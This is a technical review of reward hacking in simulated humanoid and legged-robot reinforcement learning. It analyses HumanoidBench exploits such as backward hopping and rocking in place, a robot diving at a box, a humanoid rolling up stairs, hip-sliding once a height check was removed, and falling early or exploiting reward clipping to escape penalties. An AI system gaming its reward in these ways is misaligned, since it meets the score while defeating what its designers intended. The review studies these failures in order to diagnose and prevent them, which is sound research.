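Two of the study's authors watched 257 clips from four benchmarks, including 67 from HumanoidBench, to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) on a five-point scale and, for most benchmarks, also rated naturalness. The clips came in random order, and the raters could not see which method had produced each one.

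The study divided each HumanoidBench return by 700, the benchmark's success mark, and capped the result at 1. Nine of the 67 policies scored above 75%, and raters judged all nine unnatural, giving them a naturalness score of 2 or less. The study describes policies on both the walking and crawling tasks as flailing frenetically. A score of 75% is a return of 525, so some of the nine may have fallen short of the success mark.

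Like those nine, the low-scoring policies looked unnatural. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, 70 were at the very bottom of the scale, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. The ratings show that a policy can score above 75% without walking or crawling the way a person would, and that none of the methods reliably combined success with natural movement. They don't show that a higher score makes the movement worse. Nine out of 67 is not a rate of exploitation, because the researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores.

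The completion ratings allow a comparison between HumanoidBench and the other benchmarks. This table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the raters and the benchmark put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
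| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (simulated care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The raters and the score mostly agreed on Meta-World but only weakly on HumanoidBench, where the raters were much stricter than the score. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the gap to a reward that gives credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling. They also point out that forward speed is hard to judge on video when the gait is poor, so part of the disagreement may be the raters' error. In addition, the average rating was 0.10, so most ratings must have been close to the bottom, and such low variation tends to weaken a correlation. The correlation of 0.26 therefore suggests roughly that the score and the raters were measuring different things, but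 it is a poor estimate of how much they differed.

The study had only two raters, both of them authors who knew its purpose. When both rated the same clip, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness ratings at only 0.54, though these figures come from just 24 and 17 pairs of ratings across all the benchmarks. The study includes only two HumanoidBench tasks, so the benchmark's interval in the table is probably too narrow. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small, but argue that most people would agree with a negative finding about such low naturalness. That seems right for a humanoid that flails its way down a track, though the argument would be weaker if the ratings had been in the middle of the scale.

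Having an AI system judge the videos may not solve the problem, since the two methods that relied on Claude's judgement did not produce consistently natural movement either. Across the four benchmarks, Claude's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. According to the study, this suggests that the judge is least reliable on the best policies. On HumanoidBench, though, Claude might have been right to disagree with a high score, and an average across all four benchmarks can't distinguish correct disagreements from errors.

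In Assistax, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Hopping backwards and rocking in place

Learning algorithms often produce strange gaits, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues used two scripted policies to test whether the nine learned policies' movement was a quirk of training or a result of weaknesses in the reward. One script hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies. The scripts were not trained on these tasks, so the reward formulas themselves allow high scores for unnatural movement. The researchers do not specify which script was for which task, but judging by the formulas, the hop was probably for walking and the rocking for crawling.

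The hopping robot keeps its head high and its torso nearly vertical, and it moves along the track at close to 1 metre per second while facing backward. All four factors in the walking formula can therefore be close to their maximum. Even if hopping lowers the effort factor to 0.8, an average speed factor of 0.66 is enough for 525 points, and 0.875 is enough for 700.

The backward hop works only if the benchmark measures speed along the track. The main text of *HumanoidBench* describes it that way, but the appendix defines speed relative to the robot's own body, with forward as positive. By that definition, a robot travelling backwards would have a speed of minus 1 and earn almost nothing. The backward hop's high score suggests that the benchmark as implemented follows the main text. If so, using the appendix's definition would have blocked this trick, although a forward hop would still score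 well.

Rocking works because the crawling formula adds points for speed to points for pose. A robot in the right pose already has around 600 points before it moves, more than the 525 it needs for 75%. The speed term is never negative, so the robot gains points as it rocks forward and loses none as it rocks back. If the forward half of each swing always reached 1 metre per second, the speed term would average about a half and add 0.2 points per step. A robot that ends up where it started would then get a return of about 780 to 800, well past the success mark.

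The same trick would work poorly in the walking task. The speed term there multiplies all the other reward terms, so a robot that moved forward only half the time would lose about half its reward.

When BIRD compares methods on HumanoidBench, it reports the average forward speed over the whole episode as a fraction of the 1 metre per second target. For crawling, it multiplies this by the share of steps spent in the tunnel. This measure would have caught the rocking, because a robot that rocks back and forth has an average forward speed of about zero. The backward hop would still pass, because the measure does not include which way the robot faces. The five methods that ranked policies by the reference reward did not use this measure to choose winners.

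### Planning on the same reward

In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) had already optimized for the benchmark's rewards with a different method, model predictive control, which involves no training. At each moment, the program simulates possible movements a short way into the future, picks the best, carries out its first part, and then plans again. For walking, the program looked 0.35 seconds ahead.

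The clearest misbehaviour appeared in a task called push, in which the robot has to move a box to a target point on a table. The reward per step is

reward = 1,000 × success − distance from box to target − 0.1 × distance from left hand to box

with the distances in metres. Success means that the box is within 5 centimetres of the target, and at that moment the episode ends. The formula contains no term for posture. Under this reward, the robot threw itself at the box to get it to the target as fast as possible, and ended up in positions from which it could not recover. A fall after the box arrives costs nothing, because there are no more steps to lose.

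Whether this counts as an exploit depends on how fully the description captures the task. The robot did move the box to the target, which is all the benchmark requires. But a designer who wanted a useful robot would be unlikely to accept a dive that leaves it on the floor, and Meser and colleagues note that the robot can't perform any further task after the dive.

Their second finding was that the planner did well at first under the benchmark's walking reward, but its median reward over six runs fell almost to zero when they let the episode run past two seconds. They concluded that HumanoidBench's episodes are too short, at two seconds for walking and standing, and that short episodes encourage policies that may not keep the robot balanced afterwards.

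The figure of two seconds does not match the benchmark's description, which gives a walking episode 1,000 control steps at 50 per second, or 20 seconds. BIRD also lists 1,000 environment steps for the task. The difference probably comes from the physics engine's time step of 0.002 seconds, since 1,000 of those steps last exactly two seconds. The same explanation fits the push task, which has 500 steps. Meser and colleagues give its length as one second, but at 50 control steps per second it would last ten.

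For walking, their criticism of episode length does not hold against the benchmark as described. A robot that walked perfectly for two seconds and then collapsed would score about 100 points out of 1,000, far below success. The collapse also reflects the planner more than the reward. The planner looks only 0.35 seconds ahead, so it can't account for a later fall, even one that will lose it most of the episode's points. By the definition used so far, that is a failure to find the high-scoring behaviour, not an exploit. The confusion over step length may also affect the comparison with learning algorithms. If the planner's scores cover two seconds of movement and the published ones cover 20, they are not directly comparable.

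The criticism of the push task is better supported, since the episode ends as soon as the box reaches its target. Meser and colleagues suggest giving the robot a new target each time, so that a robot on the floor could not continue.

The researchers' own fix is also the best evidence that HumanoidBench's rewards don't favour bad posture. They added seven terms for stability, including head height, balance over the feet and facing direction, plus three terms for distances to the object. The planner optimised this extended objective, and the researchers scored the resulting motion with the original reward. The motion scored higher than before and kept a realistic posture. In the extended walking test, the original reward stayed at its maximum of 1 per step.

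Good posture and a high score are therefore compatible, at least for walking, but the original reward does not require good posture. Jerkiness, measured as the average squared speed of the joints, dropped from 1.49 to 0.01 for standing but only from 1.67 to 1.45 for walking, a smaller difference than the variation between runs under the original reward. The term for facing direction would penalize the backward hop, and the original walking reward has no such term.

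### Throwing the package

In another HumanoidBench task, the robot must move a package to a target position. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the robot to walk up to the package, stand behind it and push it gently. They compared rewards from several sources, including the benchmark itself and Eureka, a method in which a language model revises rewards using only numerical feedback. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target. The robot trained with the human-written reward kicked the package, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the package reached the target.

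Their alternative, the Reward Design Agent, has a vision-language model watch the robot and report what went wrong at each stage. It is one of the two methods in the BIRD comparison that relied on video. Across four HumanoidBench tasks, its policies succeeded about as often as Eureka's but followed the instructions more closely. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports average instruction-following ratings of 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.47 for Eureka, on a scale from 0 to 1.

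This is weaker evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than the backward hop. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave the ratings, and the researchers wrote the instructions because HumanoidBench provides none. The official objective for the package task covers only where the package should end up, so a robot that throws it there meets that objective even though it ignores the researchers' instructions.

### Newer scores and what they rule out

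Policies trained directly on the reference reward have reached very high scores on some tasks. Policies using SimbaV2, a neural network design introduced by Lee, Lee and colleagues, scored about 946 on crawling and 845 on walking, where 700 counts as success on both tasks. They scored about 202 on hurdle, where the robot should run at 5 metres per second and clear obstacles. These scores are for a robot without hands after a million time steps, averaged over five training runs.

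Nobody has published naturalness ratings for those policies, but the crawling formula rules out some possibilities. A return of 946 means an average loss of 0.054 points per step, so even if the whole loss came from the speed term, that term must have averaged at least 0.86. A robot that rocked evenly in place could not get much above 800. The robots also can't have crawled backwards, because turning around would have lost them almost all of the 0.25 points for orientation. The SimbaV2 robots must have moved through the tunnel at close to the intended speed, facing forwards and with the body at about the right height and angle. How they moved their arms and legs is unknown, because no term in the formula depends on it. The walking score rules out less, since it is compatible with travelling backwards.

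Crawling, where a motionless robot can earn around 600 points, also contributes more than any other task to the SimbaV2 study's average over 14 locomotion tasks. Before averaging, the study rescales each return so that a random agent gets 0 and a successful one gets 1, with no upper limit. Crawling then scores about 1.58, walking 1.21 and hurdle 0.29. Crawling's contribution is about twice what it would be if all 14 tasks contributed equally.

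Hurdle has the opposite problem, a reward that is hard to earn by any means. It uses the walking formula with a target of 5 metres per second, and multiplies the result by 0.1 whenever the robot is touching a hurdle. *HumanoidBench* reports that robots in the original experiments learned to run at the hurdle and brace themselves to stay up after hitting it. This behaviour earns little reward, so it is a failure to discover jumping rather than an exploit.

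Later algorithms have raised the score without solving the task. A method in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) returned 344 on the hurdle task, and the best method in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returned 412. Running speed no longer seems to be the main difficulty, because the first method returned 820 on the plain running task, which has the same target speed.

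## A humanoid that rolls up the stairs, and what human raters saw

Nearly every HumanoidBench clip in the BIRD study looked unnatural, so the ratings could not show how a natural policy would have scored on the same reward. Hansen, S V and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on their own tasks in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, training a simulated humanoid with two methods that used the same task reward. With one method, the humanoid learned to walk up a staircase. With the other, it learned to roll up, which earned a higher return.

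### Two ways to control one body

The body is the CMU Humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has 56 controllable joints. Hansen and colleagues built eight tasks for it. In five of them, the policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and has to move the humanoid along a corridor, over hurdles, across gaps, around walls or up stairs. In the other three (stand, walk and run), it receives only readings from the body itself.

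In the five camera tasks, the reward is proportional to forward speed. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and ends early if any joint other than the feet touches the floor. The researchers had found that without such a rule, one of their two methods, TD-MPC2, "degenerates to highly unrealistic behavior", so the tasks already included a kind of patch for this problem.

TD-MPC2 uses model predictive control, like the planner that Meser and colleagues ran on HumanoidBench, but it plans in a learned predictive model instead of the simulator. At each step it tries 512 sequences of joint commands and uses the best 64 to generate better ones, over eight rounds. The sequences are only three steps long, so it relies on a learned estimate of all later reward. Trained end to end, as it was here, TD-MPC2 sets all 56 joints directly, and only the task's reward and termination rule shape how they move.

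The other method, Puppeteer, uses the same algorithm twice. First, a tracking agent learns to reproduce human movement from 836 motion-capture clips (recordings of people's body positions). Its instructions specify where the head, hands and feet should go next, and it has to find joint commands that move them there. Puppeteer then freezes this agent and trains a second one, the puppeteer, on the task. The puppeteer receives the camera image and sends the tracker 15 numbers, three coordinates for each of the five body parts. The tracker converts these into joint commands. Training the tracker takes about 12 days on one graphics card, and each puppeteer takes about four more.

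### Why the roll earned more

If the reward for a step is c × v, where v is forward speed and c is a constant, and each step lasts Δt seconds, then

return = c × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) = (c / Δt) × distance covered

The return therefore measures how far forward the humanoid gets before the episode ends, much like the score in the 2017 Learning to Run contest. As in Walker2D, the formula has no term for using the legs, so whichever movement takes the humanoid further earns more.

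To walk upstairs, the humanoid has to lift each foot over the next edge while balancing on the other leg, and a stumble can end the episode. Rolling presumably avoids much of that difficulty. Hansen and colleagues report that TD-MPC2 reached a higher forward speed on the stairs, and with it a higher return. They published the returns only as learning curves averaged over three training runs, so the exact size of the difference is unclear. The two methods earned similar returns on the other seven tasks.

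A body that rolls up a staircase ought to touch it with something other than its feet, so it is puzzling that the contact rule did not prevent this. Hansen and colleagues do not explain why. They put "roll" in quotation marks, so the movement may have been a tumble that landed mostly on the feet. Or the check may have covered the ground but not the steps. The rule may also have ended the episode as intended, but only after the humanoid had covered more distance than a walker would.

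### Ten pairs of clips

The researchers recruited 46 students from several universities and disciplines. Each student watched ten pairs of clips, each clip about ten seconds long, with two pairs for each camera task. Each pair showed TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer in random order. The students chose the clip that looked more "natural" and "human-like", meaning closer to the behaviour of a real human, or said the two were equally natural. The totals below are sums of the published counts.

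| Task | TD-MPC2 more natural | Equally natural | Puppeteer more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Hurdles | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Walls | 1 | 2 | 89 |
| Gaps | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Stairs | 1 | 5 | 86 |
| All five | 2 (0.4%) | 9 (2.0%) | 449 (97.6%) |

The main text gives slightly different figures, with 4% of responses for "equally natural" and 0% for TD-MPC2. It also describes the preference for Puppeteer as especially pronounced on the stairs, but the counts show that its majority was smallest there. Neither discrepancy matters much, because 449 of 460 answers favored Puppeteer.

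All 460 answers are about the same ten pairs of clips, so they show only that people agree about those 20 clips. It is unclear whether the clips are typical, because the researchers do not describe how they picked them or report how many of the three TD-MPC2 training runs ended in a roll. Still, the raters were not authors of the study, unlike the two in the BIRD study, and choosing between two clips is easier than rating them on a scale.

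Some measurements from the hurdles task are consistent with this. At the end of training, the torso averaged 96 centimetres in height with Puppeteer and 86 with TD-MPC2, so TD-MPC2's humanoid moved in more of a crouch. Its episodes were also shorter, averaging 71 steps compared with 101. But those averages cover all of training, including the early falls, so they don't show that the finished gait was less stable.

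TD-MPC2's movement looked unnatural on all five tasks but earned more reward than Puppeteer's only on the stairs. In the corridor, for instance, unnatural and natural movement earned about the same, so the reward didn't steer training toward either. On the stairs the roll earned more, so further training on that reward would be unlikely to turn it into a walk.

### Whether rolling is a valid way up

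One could object that the humanoid did climb the stairs. The reward did not require it to use its feet, and measured by reward, TD-MPC2 was the better method.

But the designers asked for more than that. Their task description lists "walking up the stairs", and they say the overall problem is to find policies that maximise reward while moving in a way that looks natural. The contact rule also suggests they wanted walking, since there is little reason to end an episode when a knee touches the floor if any way of climbing is acceptable. Hansen and colleagues themselves call the result reward hacking, and by their stated aims the roll was an exploit.

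Someone who only needed the simulated body to reach the top of the stairs could accept the roll and leave the reward unchanged. But Hansen and colleagues say the tasks mainly test how well a method combines vision with locomotion. Rolling was a poor solution for that purpose, regardless of how it looked, because a body that tumbles upwards probably needs less precise information about where each step is.

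The learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, received a reward proportional to forward speed and a signal when the episode ended. It did not receive the paper's task description, the word "walking" or the stated wish for natural movement.

### Return and success on 95 other tasks

Hansen and colleagues asked their raters about naturalness but not about whether the humanoid had done the task. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked about both. They compared TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with their own method, FB-CPR, which learns partly from motion capture. The tasks were 45 reward functions for movements such as jumping or moving forward, and 50 poses for the humanoid to reach.

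TD3 trained a new policy from scratch for every task. FB-CPR trained a single policy in advance, without any of the task rewards. That policy takes an extra input, z, a list of numbers that selects a behaviour. Training also produces a function, B, that converts any state of the body into a list of the same kind. For a new reward r, the program takes a sample of states s and computes

z = average of r(s) × B(s)

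It then runs the policy with that z, without further training, so a new reward can only select among behaviours the policy has already learned.

Motion data influences which behaviours those are. The dataset has 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours in total. During training, a separate network called the discriminator learns to tell recorded body states from those the policy produces. Its output, D, is close to 1 for a state that looks recorded and close to 0 for one that does not. Besides its main training objective, the policy is trained to collect an extra reward of log(D / (1 − D)), multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, a state the discriminator cannot place, with D at 0.5, earns nothing. A state with D at 0.9 earns 2.2, and one with D at 0.01 loses 4.6. (The actual discriminator also takes z into account, so it judges whether the movement fits the selected behaviour.)

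TD3 won on the automatic measures and lost on human-likeness, as judged by 50 people who compared clips of the two methods on the same task:

| Measure | TD3 | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on the 45 reward tasks | 249.74 | 151.68 |
| Target poses reached, by the automatic test | 98% | 48% |
| Judged more human-like on reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
| Judged more human-like on target poses | 6% | 69% |

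On the reward tasks, TD3's average return was about 65% higher, but the human evaluators judged that the two methods did what the task required about equally often. Much of TD3's extra return therefore did not correspond to greater success that people recognised. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the difference in human-likeness to rewards that don't fully specify how the body should move. This is weaker evidence of exploits than the stairs result, because a policy that jumps in an ugly way when rewarded for jumping has still done the task, and most of these figures are averages over many different tasks.

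TD3 still had the higher success rate on the target poses. The automatic test counts a pose as reached if the humanoid attains it at any point, and Tirinzoni and colleagues noticed that TD3 tended to reach poses faster but with lower-quality movement. The human evaluators appear to have been stricter than the automatic test with TD3 and more lenient with FB-CPR, since the paper reports an 11% drop for TD3 and a 6% improvement for FB-CPR. Even if both figures are percentage points, TD3 would still have reached far more of the poses.

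### What motion data rules out, and what it costs

Both methods discourage strange movements without anyone having to list them in advance. A penalty for rolling would stop rolling, but the humanoid might still shuffle upstairs on its knees. Puppeteer's reward has no penalty for either. Its high-level agent can specify only the positions of the head, hands and feet, and the tracker responds with the kind of joint movement it learned from recordings of people. The agent could in principle specify the positions of a rolling body, but the tracker would probably follow them badly unless the recordings included something similar. FB-CPR doesn't restrict commands in this way. It penalizes unfamiliar movement during training, so the finished policy can produce little of it when given a new reward.

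The loss in return varies. Puppeteer lost return only on the stairs, where the unnatural movement was faster. The tracker also didn't limit Puppeteer to situations it had trained on. After training on gaps of 10 to 40 centimetres, Puppeteer still had some success on gaps up to three times as long.

FB-CPR appears to lose much more return, earning 61% of TD3's when averaged task by task. But part of that gap arises because FB-CPR did each task without any training on it, and the comparison uses FB-CPR's average over five runs but TD3's best of five. A larger version of FB-CPR, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, raised the average return to 179.94 and the share of poses reached to 66%, so some of the original gap came from the network's size or design rather than the motion data.

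Recordings of human motion sometimes help an agent succeed. Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025) used a generative model of human motion to guide the training of a Unitree G1 robot on tasks such as opening a drawer, and report that the robot found solutions that reinforcement learning alone did not. This makes sense if the main difficulty is finding any good movement. When a fast but unacceptable movement is easy to find, as on the stairs, the same guidance is likely to lower the return.

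Motion data is also useful only to the extent that the recordings match the task. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that FB-CPR performs poorly on ground movements, which are unlike most of its recordings, so it would be a doubtful choice for a crawling benchmark. The humanoid also sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when it falls or stands. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to learn from human demonstrations either produced unnatural movement or needed separate tuning for each motion.

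Humanlike movement also doesn't guarantee that the body is doing the right thing. The Dancer of the 2018 prosthetics contest earned its score by walking backwards. If the recordings included people walking backwards, a controller trained on them could earn the same score in the same way, with a more natural gait.

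## Fall checks and penalties: sliding on the hips and ending the episode early

Walker2D, the 2017 running contest and Hansen and colleagues' stairs task all end an episode early if the body falls. One research team deliberately removed such a rule, and a simulated humanoid then moved in a way the rule had prevented. In other tasks, the rule itself can be exploited because a robot that falls also stops collecting penalties.

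### A humanoid without a height rule

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called PPGA. Most learning algorithms look for the one policy with the highest return. PPGA builds a collection of policies that move in different ways, and tries to make each of them good. For walking bodies, it tells gaits apart by foot contact:

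foot contact = steps in which the foot touches the ground ÷ all steps in the episode

PPGA sorts a humanoid's gaits into a grid by the share of time each foot touches the ground, and searches for the best policy for each cell. One published gait is a fast jump in which the left foot touches the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%. These experiments ran in Brax, a GPU-parallel simulator. The reward favoured forward progress and stability, and penalised energy use.

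The team later told Dharna and colleagues about a variation in which it removed the minimum torso height to see what PPGA would find. The team had assumed that no humanoid could reach the corner of the grid where both feet hardly ever touch the ground. Without the height rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air as if gliding. Contact with the ground was close to zero for both feet.

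This is a first-hand anecdote that gives no speed, return or number of runs. It also doesn't name the simulator, but the team presumably used Brax, as it did in its published Humanoid experiments.

The researchers had removed the height rule themselves, so the slide did not beat the benchmark as shipped. PPGA also favours unfamiliar gaits, because it treats a policy that fills an empty cell as progress even if the policy is slow. An ordinary algorithm would keep the slide only if it earned more reward than the other movements it had tried. It is therefore unclear whether sliding would earn more reward than walking. The anecdote does show that the height rule, not the reward, had prevented this movement.

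Ending an episode when the robot falls saves computing time and makes learning easier, according to Dharna and colleagues. A learning algorithm evaluates an action by the reward that follows it. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the energy penalties from the thrashing make the good steps look worse than they were. Ending the episode at the fall avoids this. The rule also prevents sliding on the hips, though that was not its main purpose.

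### When falling is cheaper than walking

When a step's penalties outweigh its rewards, a robot can do better by falling early.

The size of this effect depends on discounting. Most learning algorithms give less weight to later rewards, by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is often 0.99. Suppose a robot that is still learning to walk loses 0.2 points per step after all rewards and penalties. Its discounted cost over n steps is

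cost = 0.2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99)

An agent loses about 20 points if it survives for 1,000 steps, about 7.9 if it falls at step 50, and only 1.9 if it falls at step 10, so the algorithm steers the agent toward falling as early as possible.

A penalty for falling can reverse this preference, but only if it is above about 20. This threshold is the same whenever the fall happens, because the remaining steps always have a total discounted reward of about −0.2 / 0.01 = −20. The reported return, however, is usually an undiscounted sum, which gives −200 for the robot that stays up and −10 for the one that falls at step 50. With a fall penalty of 50, training would favour staying up, but the robot that falls would still have the higher score, at −60.

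This is a worked example, not an observed case. The main sign that the problem matters in practice is that designers guard against it. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) keeps the reward from going negative by multiplying a survival term, which is 1 while the robot stays close to a reference path and 0 otherwise, by an efficiency term between 0 and 1. Wasteful steps then earn little reward, but lasting longer cannot lower the return.

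Adding a survival bonus larger than the usual loss has a similar effect. It can also reward a body for doing nothing, as it did with the motionless skeleton in 2017. A survival-bonus threshold also failed on a Unitree G1 robot, as described below.

The algorithm also has to distinguish a fall from the end of the allotted time. Rudin and colleagues stopped each ANYmal episode after 20 seconds. An algorithm that treats this time-out as a fall learns that all rewards and penalties end there, although the robot could have carried on. At a time-out, they therefore added the reward that the algorithm predicted for the steps that would have followed. In the example above, this would subtract about 20 more points of expected losses from a surviving robot's total, so reaching the time limit would not let it avoid those losses. They noted that the standard Gym interface did not distinguish time-outs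 from falls.

Discounting can also encourage a robot to put off walking. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot has to reach a target and gets the main reward only at the end of the episode. Penalties apply throughout and are larger while it walks, so it benefits from delaying walking as long as possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty delayed by 100 steps counts 37% as much.

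### The death term in Isaac Gym

Isaac Gym's Ant and Humanoid tasks use an explicit fall penalty. Makoviychuk and colleagues give both tasks the same reward:

reward = progress + upright + heading + effort + action + joint terms + (alive if the torso is above the minimum height, death if it is below)

Progress is the humanoid's speed towards a far-off target, calculated as the reduction in distance divided by the length of the time step. As in Walker2D, it has no upper limit. The upright bonus applies when the torso leans less than about 22 degrees, and the heading bonus is largest when the body faces the target. The formula has no term for the feet, so a humanoid that slid on its hips with its torso held up could collect the progress reward and perhaps the upright bonus. The height check would stop it.

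The paper doesn't give values for the alive and death terms, so it is impossible to calculate how large a loss per step the death term could outweigh. If a typical step earns a positive reward, as it should for a robot that walks well, even a small death term is enough to discourage ending the episode early. The risk is greatest early in training, when the robot makes little progress but is still penalized for its actions.

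The effort term has a different problem. As printed, it would reward the robot for using energy, because it multiplies each command by the motor's strength and the joint's speed, which is roughly the power the motor delivers, and adds the result to the reward. The released code presumably subtracts the result instead, but that alone would leave a loophole. When a motor pushes against its joint's motion, the product is negative, so subtracting it increases the reward.

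*Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) closes this loophole by penalising the absolute value of the work done by the joints. The stated reason is to keep the policy from earning reward through inaccuracies in the simulated contacts. For example, if a flaw in the contact model pushed a leg along while the motors resisted, the joints would do negative work, and a penalty on signed work would add to the reward.

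### Clipping the reward at zero

The legged_gym code, which Rudin and colleagues released with their ANYmal work, adds up the reward terms for each step and replaces any negative total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a later framework built on legged_gym, does the same through a setting called only_positive_rewards, which is on by default according to the framework's *legged robot config*.

Rudin and colleagues do not mention clipping in their main description of the reward. It is probably meant to remove the advantage of falling, since a robot gains nothing by ending the episode early if no step's reward can be negative. But a robot that expects zero reward from every remaining step also has no reason to avoid a fall.

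As a side effect, further penalties no longer count once the total reaches zero. This is easy to calculate from the published weights for a re-creation of the ANYmal task with a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. In MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, perfect tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate earns 1.5, and the torque penalty is 0.0002 times the sum of the squared torques at the 12 joints. The table leaves out the other terms and the final multiplication by the time step.

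| Torque at every joint (newton-metres) | Tracking reward | Torque penalty | Total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2.16 | −0.66 | 0 |

A robot using 30 newton-metres gains no reward by reducing its torque to 25. Early in training, when a robot tracks its commands badly and earns only 0.3, the torque penalty cancels its whole reward at just 11 or so newton-metres per joint.

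Because the reward is clipped at zero on each step separately, the clip also favours concentrating bad movement in short bursts. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for ten steps and incurs 3 points of penalties. If the penalties are spread evenly, the robot ends with 7 points. If they all fall in one step, that step earns zero instead of −2, and the robot ends with 9. This follows from the formula, but finding out whether trained robots take advantage of it would require measurements.

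LeggedGym-Ex also allows a penalty for falling, which it keeps separate from the ordinary reward sum. Its *Developing Custom Reward Functions* suggests a weight of 1 to 10, but the framework multiplies every weight by the length of the time step, which was 0.02 seconds in the ANYmal work. A weight of 10 would then become a penalty of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, that outweighs a continuing loss of only 0.002 points per step, so it would do little to discourage falling if someone turned clipping off.

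In its advice on avoiding reward hacking, the same guide warns against rewarding forward speed alone. Its corrected version is supposed to require "active stepping", but the added condition checks whether the robot has received a command to move, not whether its feet are stepping. A robot told to walk forward could therefore earn the same reward by sliding on its hips, unless another rule stopped it.

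### Violations that shrink future reward

*CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), proposed replacing most penalties with limits. The designer sets a limit for each unwanted quantity, such as 3 newton-metres of torque at a joint, and exceeding that limit reduces all the reward the robot can still earn.

At each step, the program compares every violation with the largest recent violation of the same limit, and calculates

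δ = p × (violation ÷ largest recent violation)

where the fraction cannot exceed 1 and p sets how strict the limit is. It takes the highest δ across all the limits and multiplies the reward from that step onward by 1 − δ. Suppose a joint exceeds its limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 1, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. After ten such steps in a row, it keeps about 26%. The simulated robot carries on moving throughout, because CaT applies the termination only to the reward calculation.

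This works only if rewards are not negative, which Chane-Sane and colleagues assume. If a robot expected to lose 20 points, a δ of 0.125 would cut the loss to 17.5, and the robot would benefit from breaking a limit for the same reason that it benefited from falling. Adding a constant to the reward is an easy way to satisfy this assumption. CaT also ignores some violations, a little like clipping does. Only the highest δ counts, so a smaller violation in the same step adds no penalty until the robot corrects the worse one.

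The researchers trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 limits. Limits on collisions of the knees or body and on foot impact were strict from the start, with p at 1. For the others, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, they compared CaT with other ways of enforcing the limits:

| Method | Average return | Time above the torque limit |
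|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, which builds the limits into the learning algorithm | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with every limit strict | 0 | – |
| All future reward ends at any violation | 0 | – |

The bottom two methods failed to learn. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Gradual enforcement avoids this problem. The comparison leaves out a reward with clipped penalties like the one in legged_gym, which is the patch CaT would most often replace, so it doesn't show whether CaT works better.

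### Too cautious to step

On the real Solo-12, one version of CaT was rewarded for matching the commanded speed. It often would not climb stairs sideways, and succeeded in 42.5% of 40 attempts. A second version, which treated failure to match the speed as a violation, succeeded in 85%. Standing still in front of the stairs would reduce the second version's future reward, so it had an incentive to climb. It also exceeded the torque limit more often on those stairs, 1.8% of the time compared with 0.3% for the first version. The researchers suspect that it explored unsafe movements more readily.

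*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes similar hesitation on stepping stones and balance beams, where policies trained from scratch often stop short of an obstacle rather than risk a fall. Its speed reward has the same exponential form as ANYmal's, which gives some reward even to a robot that is standing still. With ANYmal's settings and a command of 0.5 metres per second, a motionless robot gets 37% of the full speed reward.

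A rough calculation shows how a fall penalty strengthens the incentive to stand still. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect tracking at 1 point per step earns a discounted total of 100 points, and standing still earns 37. Suppose that a robot attempting an obstacle either falls immediately or crosses it and tracks perfectly from then on. Without a fall penalty, standing still earns more on average only if the chance of falling is above 63%, but a penalty of 200 points lowers that threshold to 21%. A robot that stands still also gets no practice at crossing the obstacle, so its chance of falling stays high.

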